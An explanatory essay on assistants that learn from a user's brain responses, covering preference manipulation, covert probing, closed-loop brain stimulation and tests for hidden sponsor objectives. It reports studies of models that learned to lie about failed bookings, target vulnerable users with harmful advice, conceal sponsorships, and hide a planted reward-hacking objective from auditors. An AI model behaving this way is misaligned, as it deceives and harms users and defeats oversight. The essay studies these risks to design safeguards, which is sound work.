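| Ana at the moment of each action | Making her easier to please pays off |
| Ana at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Ana at the start | The assistant holds her to goals she has outgrown |
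| Ana as she would have become without the assistant | It gives up on helping her improve her goals, and some unwanted influence can remain |
| Ana at each moment, with any change to her natural development forbidden | The assistant may be able to do almost nothing |
| Ana now, with the future ignored | Clickbait still pays, and the assistant plans badly |
| One "correct" Ana, fixed in advance | Somebody has to decide who she is |
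| Every Ana she could become, none of whom may be worse off than with an inactive assistant | One dissenting Ana can block everything |

They find that all eight either allow unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without having settled the question.

Ana's specification ranks her stated goals above her reactions. That protects her from an assistant that follows every passing response, but not from one that changes the goals she states. Forbidding all influence would be a mistake, because Ana wants help getting down to one cup of coffee a day, and if the help works, she will probably want less coffee at breakfast.

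### Models that learned to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would find the second path by itself. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

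Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error, and users tended to give bad ratings when told about it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage users tempted by drugs or violence.

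The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and gave them harmful advice, while treating the other 98% properly. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. An average over all users would therefore be weak evidence of whether a system like this was safe for Ana.

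Neither of the two main remedies worked reliably. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The other remedy used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The log in Ana's specification therefore cannot rely on the assistant's account of why it acted.

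These results are from 2024, the models had at most 27 billion parameters, and none of the feedback came from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. An assistant trained on Ana's brain responses would also learn from a kind of rating, which she would give without pressing anything.

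### Steering without knowing it

People can give such ratings without realising that a machine is using them. In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016), participants watched a cursor jump around a grid with a target in one corner. In EEG from 19 people, each jump produced a response that peaked after about 180 milliseconds, and its size depended on how far the jump strayed from the direction of the target.

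The researchers then used the responses to steer the cursor. A decoder classified each response as favourable or unfavourable, and the cursor became more likely to move in directions that had drawn favourable responses. On a four-by-four grid, a cursor moving at random needed an average of 27 moves to reach the target, the cursor guided by EEG needed 13, and a simulated cursor with perfect feedback needed 10. On a six-by-six grid, which the researchers had not used to train the decoder, the averages were 90, 23 and 14 moves, respectively.

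The participants did not know that they were influencing the cursor. This did not work against them in the experiment, since the cursor went to the target they had in mind. But someone who does not know that their reactions control a system cannot decide to stop controlling it or notice if those reactions start being used for another purpose.

### Cognitive probing

Each cursor jump in that experiment also tested the participant's reaction. Krol, Haselager and Zander described the general technique in 2020 as cognitive probing, in which a system provokes a reaction to learn from it. Over many probes, the system can learn preferences that no single response would reveal.

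A single neural response is weak evidence. *Tracing Pilots’ Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* gives 65 to 95% as the typical accuracy of decoders that classify one response at a time. Suppose Ana's assistant uses a decoder that is right 70% of the time to find out whether she would prefer the coast or the mountains. If it slips nine pairs of pictures into her day and goes with the majority result, it will be right about 90% of the time, provided the errors are independent. Ana would notice only that her screen showed more landscapes than usual.

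The same method could reveal how much she would pay. The assistant might show her a fare of $240, watch her reaction, and then pretend to find one at $190. This also misleads her, because $190 looks cheaper after she has seen $240.

An assistant with no reason to manipulate its user may still have a reason to probe them. Everitt and colleagues examine designs in which the agent gains nothing by changing what its user's feedback seems to favour. Such an agent can still gain by making the feedback more informative. This is usually welcome, but the researchers warn that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user. With a headband, an assistant can probe the user less obtrusively, because the user does not have to answer.

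Probing can also change the preference it is meant to measure. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often form preferences while being asked about them, and that the wording of the question affects what they come to prefer. After choosing between two options, people tend to value the chosen one more, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand. If Ana had never thought about the coast, a week of beach pictures followed by a question about beaches could create the preference that the assistant then records as hers.

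### Shifting preferences and brain activity

The most direct evidence that feedback from a person's own brain can change what they like comes from decoded neurofeedback, in which people see a score computed from their brain activity and learn to raise it. In *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region* (2016), Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues used it to change how much people liked particular faces.

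Participants first rated 400 faces from 1 to 10. The researchers then used a brain scanner to build a decoder for each person that estimated these ratings from patterns in the cingulate cortex, a region deep in the middle of the brain. Over three days, participants looked at 15 faces they had rated as neutral, and after each one they tried to make a green disk grow by regulating their brain activity. A larger disk earned them more money, but nobody told them which brain activity would make it grow. For 12 people the disk grew when the pattern resembled liking, and for another 12 it grew when the pattern resembled disliking.

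The first group came to like the faces more, and the second came to like them less. The paper's test statistics imply that the average rise was about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, and the average fall about 1.0 times. Neither group's ratings of 15 other neutral faces changed significantly, and neither did the ratings of six people who saw the same faces without neurofeedback. Participants whose brain patterns had shifted further also changed their ratings more (a correlation of 0.78, or 0.57 after allowing for the difference between the groups). When participants were asked afterwards which group they had been in, they did no better than chance.

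The experiment was very different from using a headband that sells train tickets. The participants were working hard to enlarge the disk while inside a scanner, and the researchers measured the new ratings only 20 minutes after the last session. Scalp EEG cannot pick out patterns this fine in so deep a region. But a consumer product could use the same kind of training. If Ana's headband displayed a "calm score" and gave her points for raising it, she would be learning to produce a brain pattern without knowing what else that pattern was associated with.

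Ordinary text can also be chosen to change brain activity in a particular way, at least briefly. In a 2024 study, Tuckute and colleagues scanned people's brains as they read 1,000 sentences, then used the scans to build a GPT-based model that predicts how strongly a sentence will activate the brain's language network. They used the model to select new sentences that would increase or suppress that activity, and the sentences had the intended effects in people whose scans had not been used to build the model. The response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. The experiment measured how strongly the language network responded, so it does not show that a model could pick sentences that make people agree to something.

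None of these experiments shows the full effect, in which an assistant learns from real brain responses and, as a result, changes its users' stated goals or purchases in a way they later reject. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to manipulate, but their study had no real users. Zander and colleagues' study had real users and a closed loop, but the loop served the users' own aim. In Shibata and colleagues' study, preferences changed, but the researchers chose the direction and no assistant was involved.

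### Do neural signals make manipulation worse?

A sceptic could reply that an assistant does not need an EEG headband to manipulate its user. The models in Williams and colleagues' study identified vulnerable users from text alone, and Kanwal and Tran point to recommendation systems and AI companions that already shape what people want. What a user says also reveals much more than EEG does. If Ana tells her assistant that she is lonely and behind on her rent, it can exploit that more effectively than any reading of her attention.

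The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement prepared for the European Commission, argues that systems of this kind differ fundamentally from conventional ones because they could infer hidden mental states, adapt as they interact, personalise their influence and shape thinking through continuous feedback. It adds that many of these abilities remain unevenly developed. These differences are not very convincing, because a chatbot with a memory and a rating button can already do a version of each. The case for treating neural data separately therefore has to rest on how the feedback arises.

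Neural signals can give the assistant much more feedback than explicit ratings. Suppose Ana taps a rating on two of the assistant's 40 actions a day, while the headband records a reaction to all 40. If the decoder is right 80% of the time about both good and bad reactions, the measured difference between two ways of phrasing a message is only 60% of the real difference. The assistant then needs about 2.8 times as many reactions as ratings to detect the difference. But it gets 20 times as many, so it learns about seven times as fast as it would from her taps. The advantage would be smaller if the decoder made the same errors repeatedly, and it would disappear if Ana rated most things anyway.

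The user's control over the feedback matters more. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) say brain signals have the advantage that people give them automatically and even unconsciously, but this is a disadvantage for a user who is trying to resist persuasion. Ana can leave an offer unclicked and keep her opinion to herself, but she cannot easily withhold a brain response that peaks within a fifth of a second. An assistant that reads this response could drop an argument before she objects and try another, without her ever knowing how many it had tried.

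Both differences are plausible, but neither shows that an assistant with a headband would be more persuasive than one without. A builder could check by repeating the test with real and shuffled responses on two groups of users and comparing how much their spending and stated goals changed. If both groups changed equally, the sceptic would be right about that product, and the builder would have to look for the danger in the conversation.

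### Comparing the safeguards

The most effective safeguard is probably the evening list of flagged actions, which uses brain responses only to find possible errors, never as a score to maximise. If Ana reacts badly to the news about her deadline, she can mark that item as no mistake, and the assistant's behaviour doesn't change. The assistant then judges its plans by the goals in her dated record, so it gets no reward for making her feel better about the missed claim. Everitt and colleagues analyse a related design, in which an agent judges its plans by its current reward function, regardless of how that function may later change. Under certain assumptions, the agent has no incentive to tamper with the function.

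The maker can undo this protection without noticing. If it tests two versions of the assistant and ships the one whose users had fewer bad reactions, the maker is itself maximising the score, and the version that hides bad news will tend to be chosen.

Capping the weight of brain responses is a weaker safeguard, and it helps only with tasks that also have a reliable measure of success. With a weight of 0.3, the 0.6 points that soothing gained over honesty on the first reaction shrink to 0.18. If filing the claim earns more than that, honesty scores higher overall. But the cap has to apply to the total, because one soothing message earns only 0.09 points at that weight, while ten earn 0.9.

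Comparing Ana with and without sensing can reveal influence that she has not noticed. Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence as the difference between how a person's preferences develop and how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Everitt and colleagues propose learning what feedback the user would have given under a fixed, harmless policy, but such an agent may ignore a real change of mind that would not have happened under that policy. To make the comparison, Ana could spend some weeks, chosen at random, with a version of the assistant that had never learned from her responses. Taking off the headband would not be enough, because the assistant would still act on what it had learned from her, and she might keep the habits she had formed while using it.

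The results for one person would be imprecise. If Ana's unplanned spending normally varies by about $40 from week to week, even after eight weeks with each version, a difference of less than about $40 a week could be chance. With 400 users, the maker could measure the average difference to within about $2. But if the assistant had learned to exploit 2% of them, raising each one's spending by $100 a week, the average would rise by only $2, and the maker could easily miss it. The maker would have to look for large changes in a few people as well as a shift in the average.

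Later review by the user catches harms that take time to appear. Ana may have been glad to hear on Monday that all was well, but feel differently once the refund fails to arrive. But the assistant may have influenced the user before the review, as with Alice, who was satisfied by the end. Review works better if Ana sees facts that the assistant did not select, such as missed deadlines and the cheapest fare on offer, next to the goals she had at the time. Separate software should compile this information.

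A ban on undisclosed probes must define them carefully, because anything the assistant shows Ana will provoke some reaction. A workable rule would forbid it to choose what it shows, or the timing or wording, in order to get a reading of her response, unless she has agreed to a test. It would also forbid false prices and invented news, even during an agreed test. A calibration session with planted mistakes would be allowed, because she knows that it is happening and when it ends. The EU already bans some manipulative AI, but a rule about probes could be narrower and easier to check. An auditor could replay the same situation twice, telling the assistant the second time that the headband is off. If the assistant shows beach pictures only when it expects a reading, it is showing them to get one. A model that has learned to show them whether or not it expects a reading would still pass, so the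 auditor would also need to compare it with a version that had never learned from brain responses.

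## Setting limits when the system can stimulate the brain

Ana's assistant can influence her only through what it shows and tells her, so she can look away or argue. She could do neither if it could also stimulate her brain. Surgeons have already implanted closed-loop stimulators in people with epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and depression. Those patients' experience is the best available guide to what happens when one machine both reads and alters a brain.

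### From marker to pulse

A closed-loop stimulator measures a marker, a feature of brain activity that rises and falls with a symptom. It compares the marker with a threshold to pick a dose, delivers the current through an electrode, and starts the cycle again.

In Parkinson's disease, the usual marker is the strength of the beta rhythm (13 to 30 cycles a second) in the deep brain regions that control movement. This rhythm tends to be strong when the patient is slow and stiff. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes two common rules. Suppose a patient's beta strength ranges from 10 to 30. A single-threshold device typically switches at the midpoint, 20, and reacts to bursts lasting more than half a second. A dual-threshold device would raise the current above 26, lower it below 14 and otherwise leave it alone, adjusting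 over minutes.

Neither rule checks whether the patient is stiff. Across patients, beta strength explains only 17 to 20% of the variation in the severity of movement symptoms, though it may track changes within one person better. Heartbeats and movement can also contaminate the recording and trigger or suppress stimulation by mistake. This is more serious than a false activation in Ana's headband, which might send an e-mail, because it changes the current in the patient's brain.

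### What the Parkinson's trial showed

The largest test so far is ADAPT-PD, which the manufacturer Medtronic ran with 68 people who were already stable on continuous stimulation. Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*, set a modest main goal, that at least half the participants would not lose much "on-time" (the hours when their symptoms were well controlled) compared with continuous stimulation. The researchers set the limit at a loss of two hours a day after the fact, and 91% passed in dual-threshold mode and 79% in single-threshold mode. The result shows that adaptive stimulation was rarely much worse than continuous stimulation, but it doesn't show that it was better.

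The average gain in dual-threshold mode was about 1.4 hours a day, but Koeglsperger and colleagues counted 22 people who did better in that mode and 13 who did worse. The trial excluded about a third of those enrolled because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their signal was too poor. Medtronic's *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA)* (2025) reports that 44 of the remaining 45 chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

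About 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though it gave them less on-time. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that they may have valued steadier symptoms or a greater sense of control, which the diary did not capture. But the patients knew when they had switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation, so hope may explain part of the preference. A designer who relied on the diary would take away the mode these patients prefer, but following their preference might leave them with worse treatment.

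Medtronic (2025) announced on 24 February 2025 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the system, which is also approved for sale in Europe. In a later study of eight patients by Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025), six stayed on the adaptive mode. The researchers had to deal with false signals that made the device adjust the wrong way.

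### Personalised stimulation for depression

Depression has no equivalent of the beta rhythm that works for most patients, so in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021) looked for a marker in one person. She was 36 and had been severely depressed since childhood, and neither drugs nor electroconvulsive therapy had helped. She had ten temporary electrodes in her brain for ten days, during which she rated her symptoms and the researchers stimulated different sites. According to UCSF's *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021), one site eased anxiety, another raised her energy and another restored pleasure. The choice of site therefore determined which part of her mood changed.

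The best marker was fast "gamma" activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. It distinguished her worse periods from her better ones with 77% accuracy. The team then implanted a permanent device that monitored the amygdala and, whenever gamma activity crossed a threshold, stimulated a reward-related region for six seconds at 1 milliamp. She could not feel the stimulation. Her score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days, and below 10, which counts as remission, some months later.

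This result came from one patient, with no placebo comparison, and some of the clinicians rating her knew when the stimulation was on. The two largest controlled trials of ordinary, continuous stimulation for depression failed, which is another reason for caution. Krystal, Chang and colleagues, in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, report response rates of 20% with stimulation and 14% with sham in one trial, and 20% and 17% in the other. Continuous stimulation of a different area looked more promising in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers predict therapeutic outcomes in depression* (2025), where half of 26 patients responded, but during a phase when they knew they were receiving it.

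Scangos's university is now running a trial of the personalised method, PRESIDIO, planned for 12 patients. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* reports lasting benefit among the first four, but without a control group. The last stage, which *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* described as still under way in December 2025, tests whether the marker helps. Patients receive stimulation triggered by their marker for one period and stimulation on a fixed schedule for another, without knowing which they are getting. If they do equally well on both, the marker is not contributing much. The FDA has so far approved the device for epilepsy but not for depression, according to UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression*.

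### Changes in mood, personality and agency

Scangos's patient welcomed how stimulation changed her. BBRF's *Positive Preliminary Results in Highly Personalized Deep-Brain Stimulation Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression* quotes her as saying that "my lens of the world changed" and that she had returned to her best self. Other changes are harder to call a recovery. In 2014, Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music under stimulation. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

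Patients and the people around them do not always notice the same changes. When Lewis and colleagues interviewed people with Parkinson's disease a year after surgery, caregivers reported personality changes about twice as often as patients did. In a French study by Schüpbach and colleagues, many patients had marital problems after medically successful operations, and some said they no longer felt like themselves. Doctors and patients can also disagree about how much stimulation should lift a patient's mood. Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins discuss a man who asked for a higher setting because it made him happier, and whose doctor refused.

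Losing an implant can also hurt. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of a device that recorded her brain activity and warned her of likely seizures. She came to feel that it was part of her. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she and her husband offered to remortgage their house to keep it, but surgeons removed it. Her implant never stimulated her brain, so people can come to depend on a device that only reads. Other participants reacted very differently, and one told the philosopher Frederic Gilbert and his colleagues that the constant warnings made him feel less in control.

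These accounts cannot show how common such changes are. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that surgeons have implanted at least 300,000 deep brain stimulators, while many of the best-known stories concern one person each. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen argued in 2018 that a large ethical literature on personality change rests on very little first-hand evidence. It is also hard to know what caused a change. Parkinson's disease affects mood, its drugs can make people impulsive, and doctors usually cut the dose after surgery. Being able to move again can itself strain a marriage that had adapted to the illness. The most convincing cases are those in which the change disappears when stimulation stops and returns when it resumes, as with the Johnny Cash fan.

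### When stimulation changes the judge

Suppose Ana has an implant for depression that can be set to off, low or high. She spends a month on each setting, and at the end of each month she rates all three from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| Setting she rates | Rated with the stimulator off | Rated on the low dose | Rated on the high dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low dose | 7 | 7 | 5 |
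| High dose | 4 | 6 | 9 |

Ana rates her satisfaction 3 with the stimulator off, 7 on the low dose and 9 on the high dose, so a system that relies on these ratings chooses the high dose. But she prefers the high dose only while she is on it, and prefers the low dose when she is on that or the stimulator is off. Asking her more often would not help, because her answers are already sincere.

One remedy is to accept a setting only if Ana prefers it both when the stimulator is off and when she is living with that setting. Here, only the low dose passes. But her judgment isn't neutral when the stimulator is off either. Severe depression can make people believe that nothing will help, and if she rated every option 1 with the stimulator off, the rule would exclude a treatment she might be grateful for.

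In 2004, Leentjens and colleagues described a real conflict of this kind. A 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease became manic under stimulation and ran up serious debts. Turning the stimulation down ended the mania but left him bedridden. His doctors judged him competent to decide only when it was turned down, so they asked him then. He chose to have the stimulation back and to live in a psychiatric hospital. That choice is at least easier to respect than the same choice made while he was manic.

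### Limits a designer can set

Scangos and colleagues limited the dose tightly, to bursts of six seconds at 1 milliamp and no more than 300 bursts a day. The daily cap was meant to protect the patient's sleep, but the device detected her marker 468 times on an average day, so at least a third of detections went untreated. If her depression had worsened, the cap would have withheld the most treatment when she seemed to need it. Dose limits also don't control when the device stimulates. Software free to choose the timing could save its 300 bursts for moments when relief would make Ana more willing to spend money, so the timing rule has to be fixed too.

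NeuroNews International's *Five questions every neurosurgeon should ask before implanting an AI-enabled neural device* warns that these devices keep updating after surgery and are configured by people the surgeon has never met. The ceiling on stimulation is therefore safest in a part of the device that remote updates cannot change, but correcting a badly chosen ceiling then requires a clinic visit or even an operation.

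The user should also choose the target in advance, while off stimulation, and it should describe her life rather than her marker. "I want to get up and see my friends" is a better target than "low gamma activity", since stimulation might lower gamma activity without making her any better. People learn what they want from treatment by living with it, so she should be able to change the target. Ana, for example, may ask for energy and then discover that she values calm more. But a change she requests under stimulation could wait until she has confirmed it with the stimulator off.

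An off switch has to work without the decoder, the assistant or a network connection, because any of these may be the problem. But abruptly stopping long-term stimulation in Parkinson's disease can bring symptoms back quickly and, in rare cases, endanger the patient's life. For these patients, the first button should return the device to a fixed setting that their doctors know to be safe, and a full stop should be a separate step. Koeglsperger and colleagues likewise recommend continuous stimulation as the default when the signal is unreliable. Someone who is manic and feels wonderful is unlikely to press the switch. Giving a relative a second switch would help, but the relative could also use it to turn off a change that only the relative dislikes.

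Reviewing the limits with stimulation both on and off requires off periods long enough for the effects to wear off, and these can be miserable or unsafe. Where stopping completely would be dangerous, a lower dose is a workable substitute. A patient who can feel the current also knows whether it is on, so her expectations affect her answers. Doses too weak to feel, like those in the depression case, allow a fairer comparison, but the patient then needs a log of every burst because she cannot tell when the device is acting on her. She should also name beforehand a person or rule to decide which review counts if her answers still differ between the two.

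The last limit is that the general assistant should have no path to the stimulator. An assistant that learns from Ana's reactions and also controls a current in her reward system could earn its reward by stimulating her, without doing anything useful for her. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest adding sleep, voice and facial data from ordinary smart devices to the signals that guide stimulation. This could help Ana, since an assistant that knows she slept two hours could prevent a badly timed dose of stimulation. But the assistant could instead put that information in a report for her doctor, who would decide whether to change the settings.

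Even without any connection to the implant, an assistant could set off a burst by choosing when to tell Ana upsetting news, if such news raises her marker. The daily cap limits how often this can happen. A builder could also check whether bursts cluster after the assistant's messages, but some clustering would occur even if the assistant weren't trying to cause bursts, because it will sometimes have to give her bad news.

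Designers should decide how to handle the end of treatment before a patient's first implant, while the patient can still refuse it. Tu (2026) notes that the safety evidence on implanted interfaces is fragmented, and lists the loss of functions that participants depend on among the harms reported in studies. An implant could outlast the company that made it if it runs without the company's servers and another clinic can adjust it. It would still need a new battery eventually, and there might be nobody left to fix its faults. Leaving a dead device in place avoids an operation, but removing it may allow another treatment later.

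### Plans for healthy users

Some companies hope to sell stimulation to healthy people. The start-up Nudge is developing a headset that uses focused ultrasound, and Merge Labs has named ultrasound as one way it hopes to exchange information with neurons. These are still plans, and results from implants are weak evidence about whether a headset could reliably change anyone's mood. But those results are a reason to be careful with healthy buyers. Fleeting and colleagues report preliminary findings that electrodes connected to the same brain circuit eased depression in patients who were badly depressed beforehand, but brought it on in patients who had not been depressed.

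## Testing the model for objectives that serve someone else

Ana's assistant could respect every limit on probing and stimulation and still steer her towards a particular seller. Ordinary quality tests would probably miss this. According to *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), telling language models to serve advertisements while they answered questions lowered their scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%. A builder therefore has to test for favouritism directly, and it helps to know first how the favouritism could have got into the model.

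### Where a third-party objective comes from

The simplest source of an objective that serves someone else is an instruction. The company that runs an assistant usually gives the model a system prompt, a block of text that users don't see, and can use it to tell the model to promote the company's partners. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* points to the motive, which is that Google and Meta make their money from advertising and Amazon from its marketplace. Text from outside the company can also steer the model. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes how content a seller supplies can turn an otherwise benign assistant towards the seller's aims, without extra permissions or false facts.

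Training data can favour a company even if nobody paid for that, for example by containing more praise of one brand than of its rivals. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) adds that sponsored answers could bias later versions of a model, because makers keep refining models on user feedback. It also reports that practical ways to remove such content from a trained model are still lacking. An advertising campaign that ended in June could therefore still affect what Ana buys in December.

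Someone could also train a model to secretly favour one party. *AI Integrity* (2026) compares the people who might try. An insider at an AI company can reach the training data directly, while a terrorist group would probably have to plant text in public datasets. For a shopping assistant, a dishonest employee or data supplier seems the most likely culprit.

The last source is a reward for engagement, which benefits the maker by keeping Ana talking or subscribed. This objective may not appear in the prompt or the training data, because the model learns it from whatever behavior earned high scores.

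An assistant that exceeds its authority has a different fault from one that serves an outsider. If Ana asks for a dinner reservation and the assistant also cancels her gym class to make room, it has overstepped, but no outsider gains. Tighter permissions would fix that. A builder can distinguish the two faults by changing who benefits. If the assistant cancels classes at any gym, it has too much freedom, but if it cancels only at gyms that compete with the maker's business partner, it is probably serving the partner.

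### Paired tests

A paired test swaps the brand, sponsor or maker while keeping the request and the facts the same. Suppose Ana wants a train to the coast, and operators A and B offer equally good tickets.

1. The tester writes two versions of the situation. In one, A is the maker's commercial partner, and in the other, B is.
2. The tester runs each version in a fresh session with the same model, settings and stored memories, and lists the operators in random order.
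3. A scorer who doesn't know which version produced a reply records what the assistant chose and how it described both options.
4. The tester compares how often the assistant chose A in the two versions. A loyal assistant would choose A equally often in both.

Ana's builder can apply the same method to seller content by replacing a seller's page with a neutral page that contains the same facts. To test for favouritism towards the maker, *DarkBench* (2025) asks models to compare AI models, name the most advanced one and rate themselves. The builder could also ask the assistant to cancel a subscription to itself, then one to a rival. If it raises doubts or offers discounts only in the first case, it may be trying to keep Ana as a customer.

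Familiar brands complicate these tests. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models chose well-known brands almost every time when the products were identical apart from brand, but that this preference disappeared when the products differed in quality. The tester should therefore attach each brand name to each product description equally often, so that the effect of fame cancels out. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) found that a model named a local supplier in every run when asked in the local language, but mostly named global suppliers when asked in English. If Ana writes in two languages, each language needs its own pair of tests.

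The options should also range from equally good to clearly different. If Bob's dishwasher agent gave the commission only a small weight, a test with machines $20 apart in value to him would not reveal the bias. The tester can widen the gap step by step to estimate how much the bias could cost the user per purchase.

If the scorer recorded only the final choice, it would miss steering through language. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studied models that recommended books. When told to persuade, the models used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for unsponsored ones, and they hedged or added warnings about unsponsored books 55 points more often. They rarely made things up. An assistant could show Ana every fare, with accurate prices, and still steer her. The scorer should also record the order of the options,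 the length and tone of each description, any missing options and whether the assistant disclosed the sponsorship.

### What chatbots do for a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or one that cost little more than half as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and chose the sponsors at random each time. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

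In a second task, the customer asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. The right-hand column shows how often models that mentioned a sponsored alternative did not disclose the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
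| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of these five to recommend the expensive flight and the most likely to hide the sponsorship, so a single score could be misleading. The same model almost never promoted a sponsored payday lender to a customer in financial trouble, while every other model in that test did so at least 60% of the time.

Telling a model to put the customer first does not reliably make it do so. Many models favored the customer more when Wu and colleagues told them to serve only the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still recommended the sponsored flight, often more than 90% of the time. The builder of Ana's assistant therefore can't assume that the model will follow the first rule of her specification just because it is in the prompt.

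The rates in Wu and colleagues' experiment show how readily a model would comply if its operator asked, not what chatbots normally do for their users today. The makers of all five models have since released newer ones. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed official documentation in May 2026 and found mostly clearly labelled advertisements, which in ChatGPT may appear below the answer. It found no documented product that auctions space inside the generated text.

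In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. A builder could have Ana's assistant prepare such a table before every purchase, but the table would not help if the assistant left out the best option.

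The replication also shows how easily a faulty scorer can produce a reassuring result. Maier and colleagues used a second language model to judge the replies. In their first attempt, the judge used up its length limit on reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded a sponsored rate of 4.7%, when the original study implied about 65%. In another case, the judge's input included the chatbot's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, and the judge wrongly scored the chatbot as having told the user about them. This produced a measured concealment rate of 3% instead of about 96%. A tester can catch such errors by first running the whole test on a version of the assistant deliberately instructed to favour B, because a test that misses this bias will also miss subtler ones.

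Test results can also go out of date when a provider updates a model without changing its name. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, compared with about 71% in the original study, and Maier and colleagues think the most likely reason is that OpenAI had updated the model. The builder should repeat the tests after every update.

### How many trials to run

A test that compares two rates, p1 and p2, needs roughly this many trials in each arm, meaning each version of the situation:

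n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means it will detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. Suppose the assistant chooses operator A 50% of the time normally and 55% of the time when A is the sponsor. Then n is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 trials per arm. If sponsorship raised the rate to 70%, about 90 per arm would be enough. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials per combination, which was enough for the large effects they found but would usually miss a five-point shift.

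The trials should cover many different requests, because running a single request 1,560 times measures the assistant's answer to that request precisely but reveals little about how it handles others. A tester who uses these trials to check 20 companies should expect about one false alarm, and repeat any positive result with new requests before accusing anyone.

### Auditing for a hidden objective

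A paired test works only if the tester has some idea of who might benefit, whereas a hidden-objective audit starts without one. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted an objective in a language model and asked other researchers to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents describing biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those biases and conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit biases it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of scoring well with reward models.

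Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three of them had its training data and its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tried unusual prompts, and used interpretability tools, which are meant to identify what a model's internal activity represents. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective. With only four teams, differences in skill might explain part of this result, but it is a good reason for auditors to ask for more access than a chat interface provides.

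Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability and searches of the training data were again essential. The researchers had used this task to develop the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

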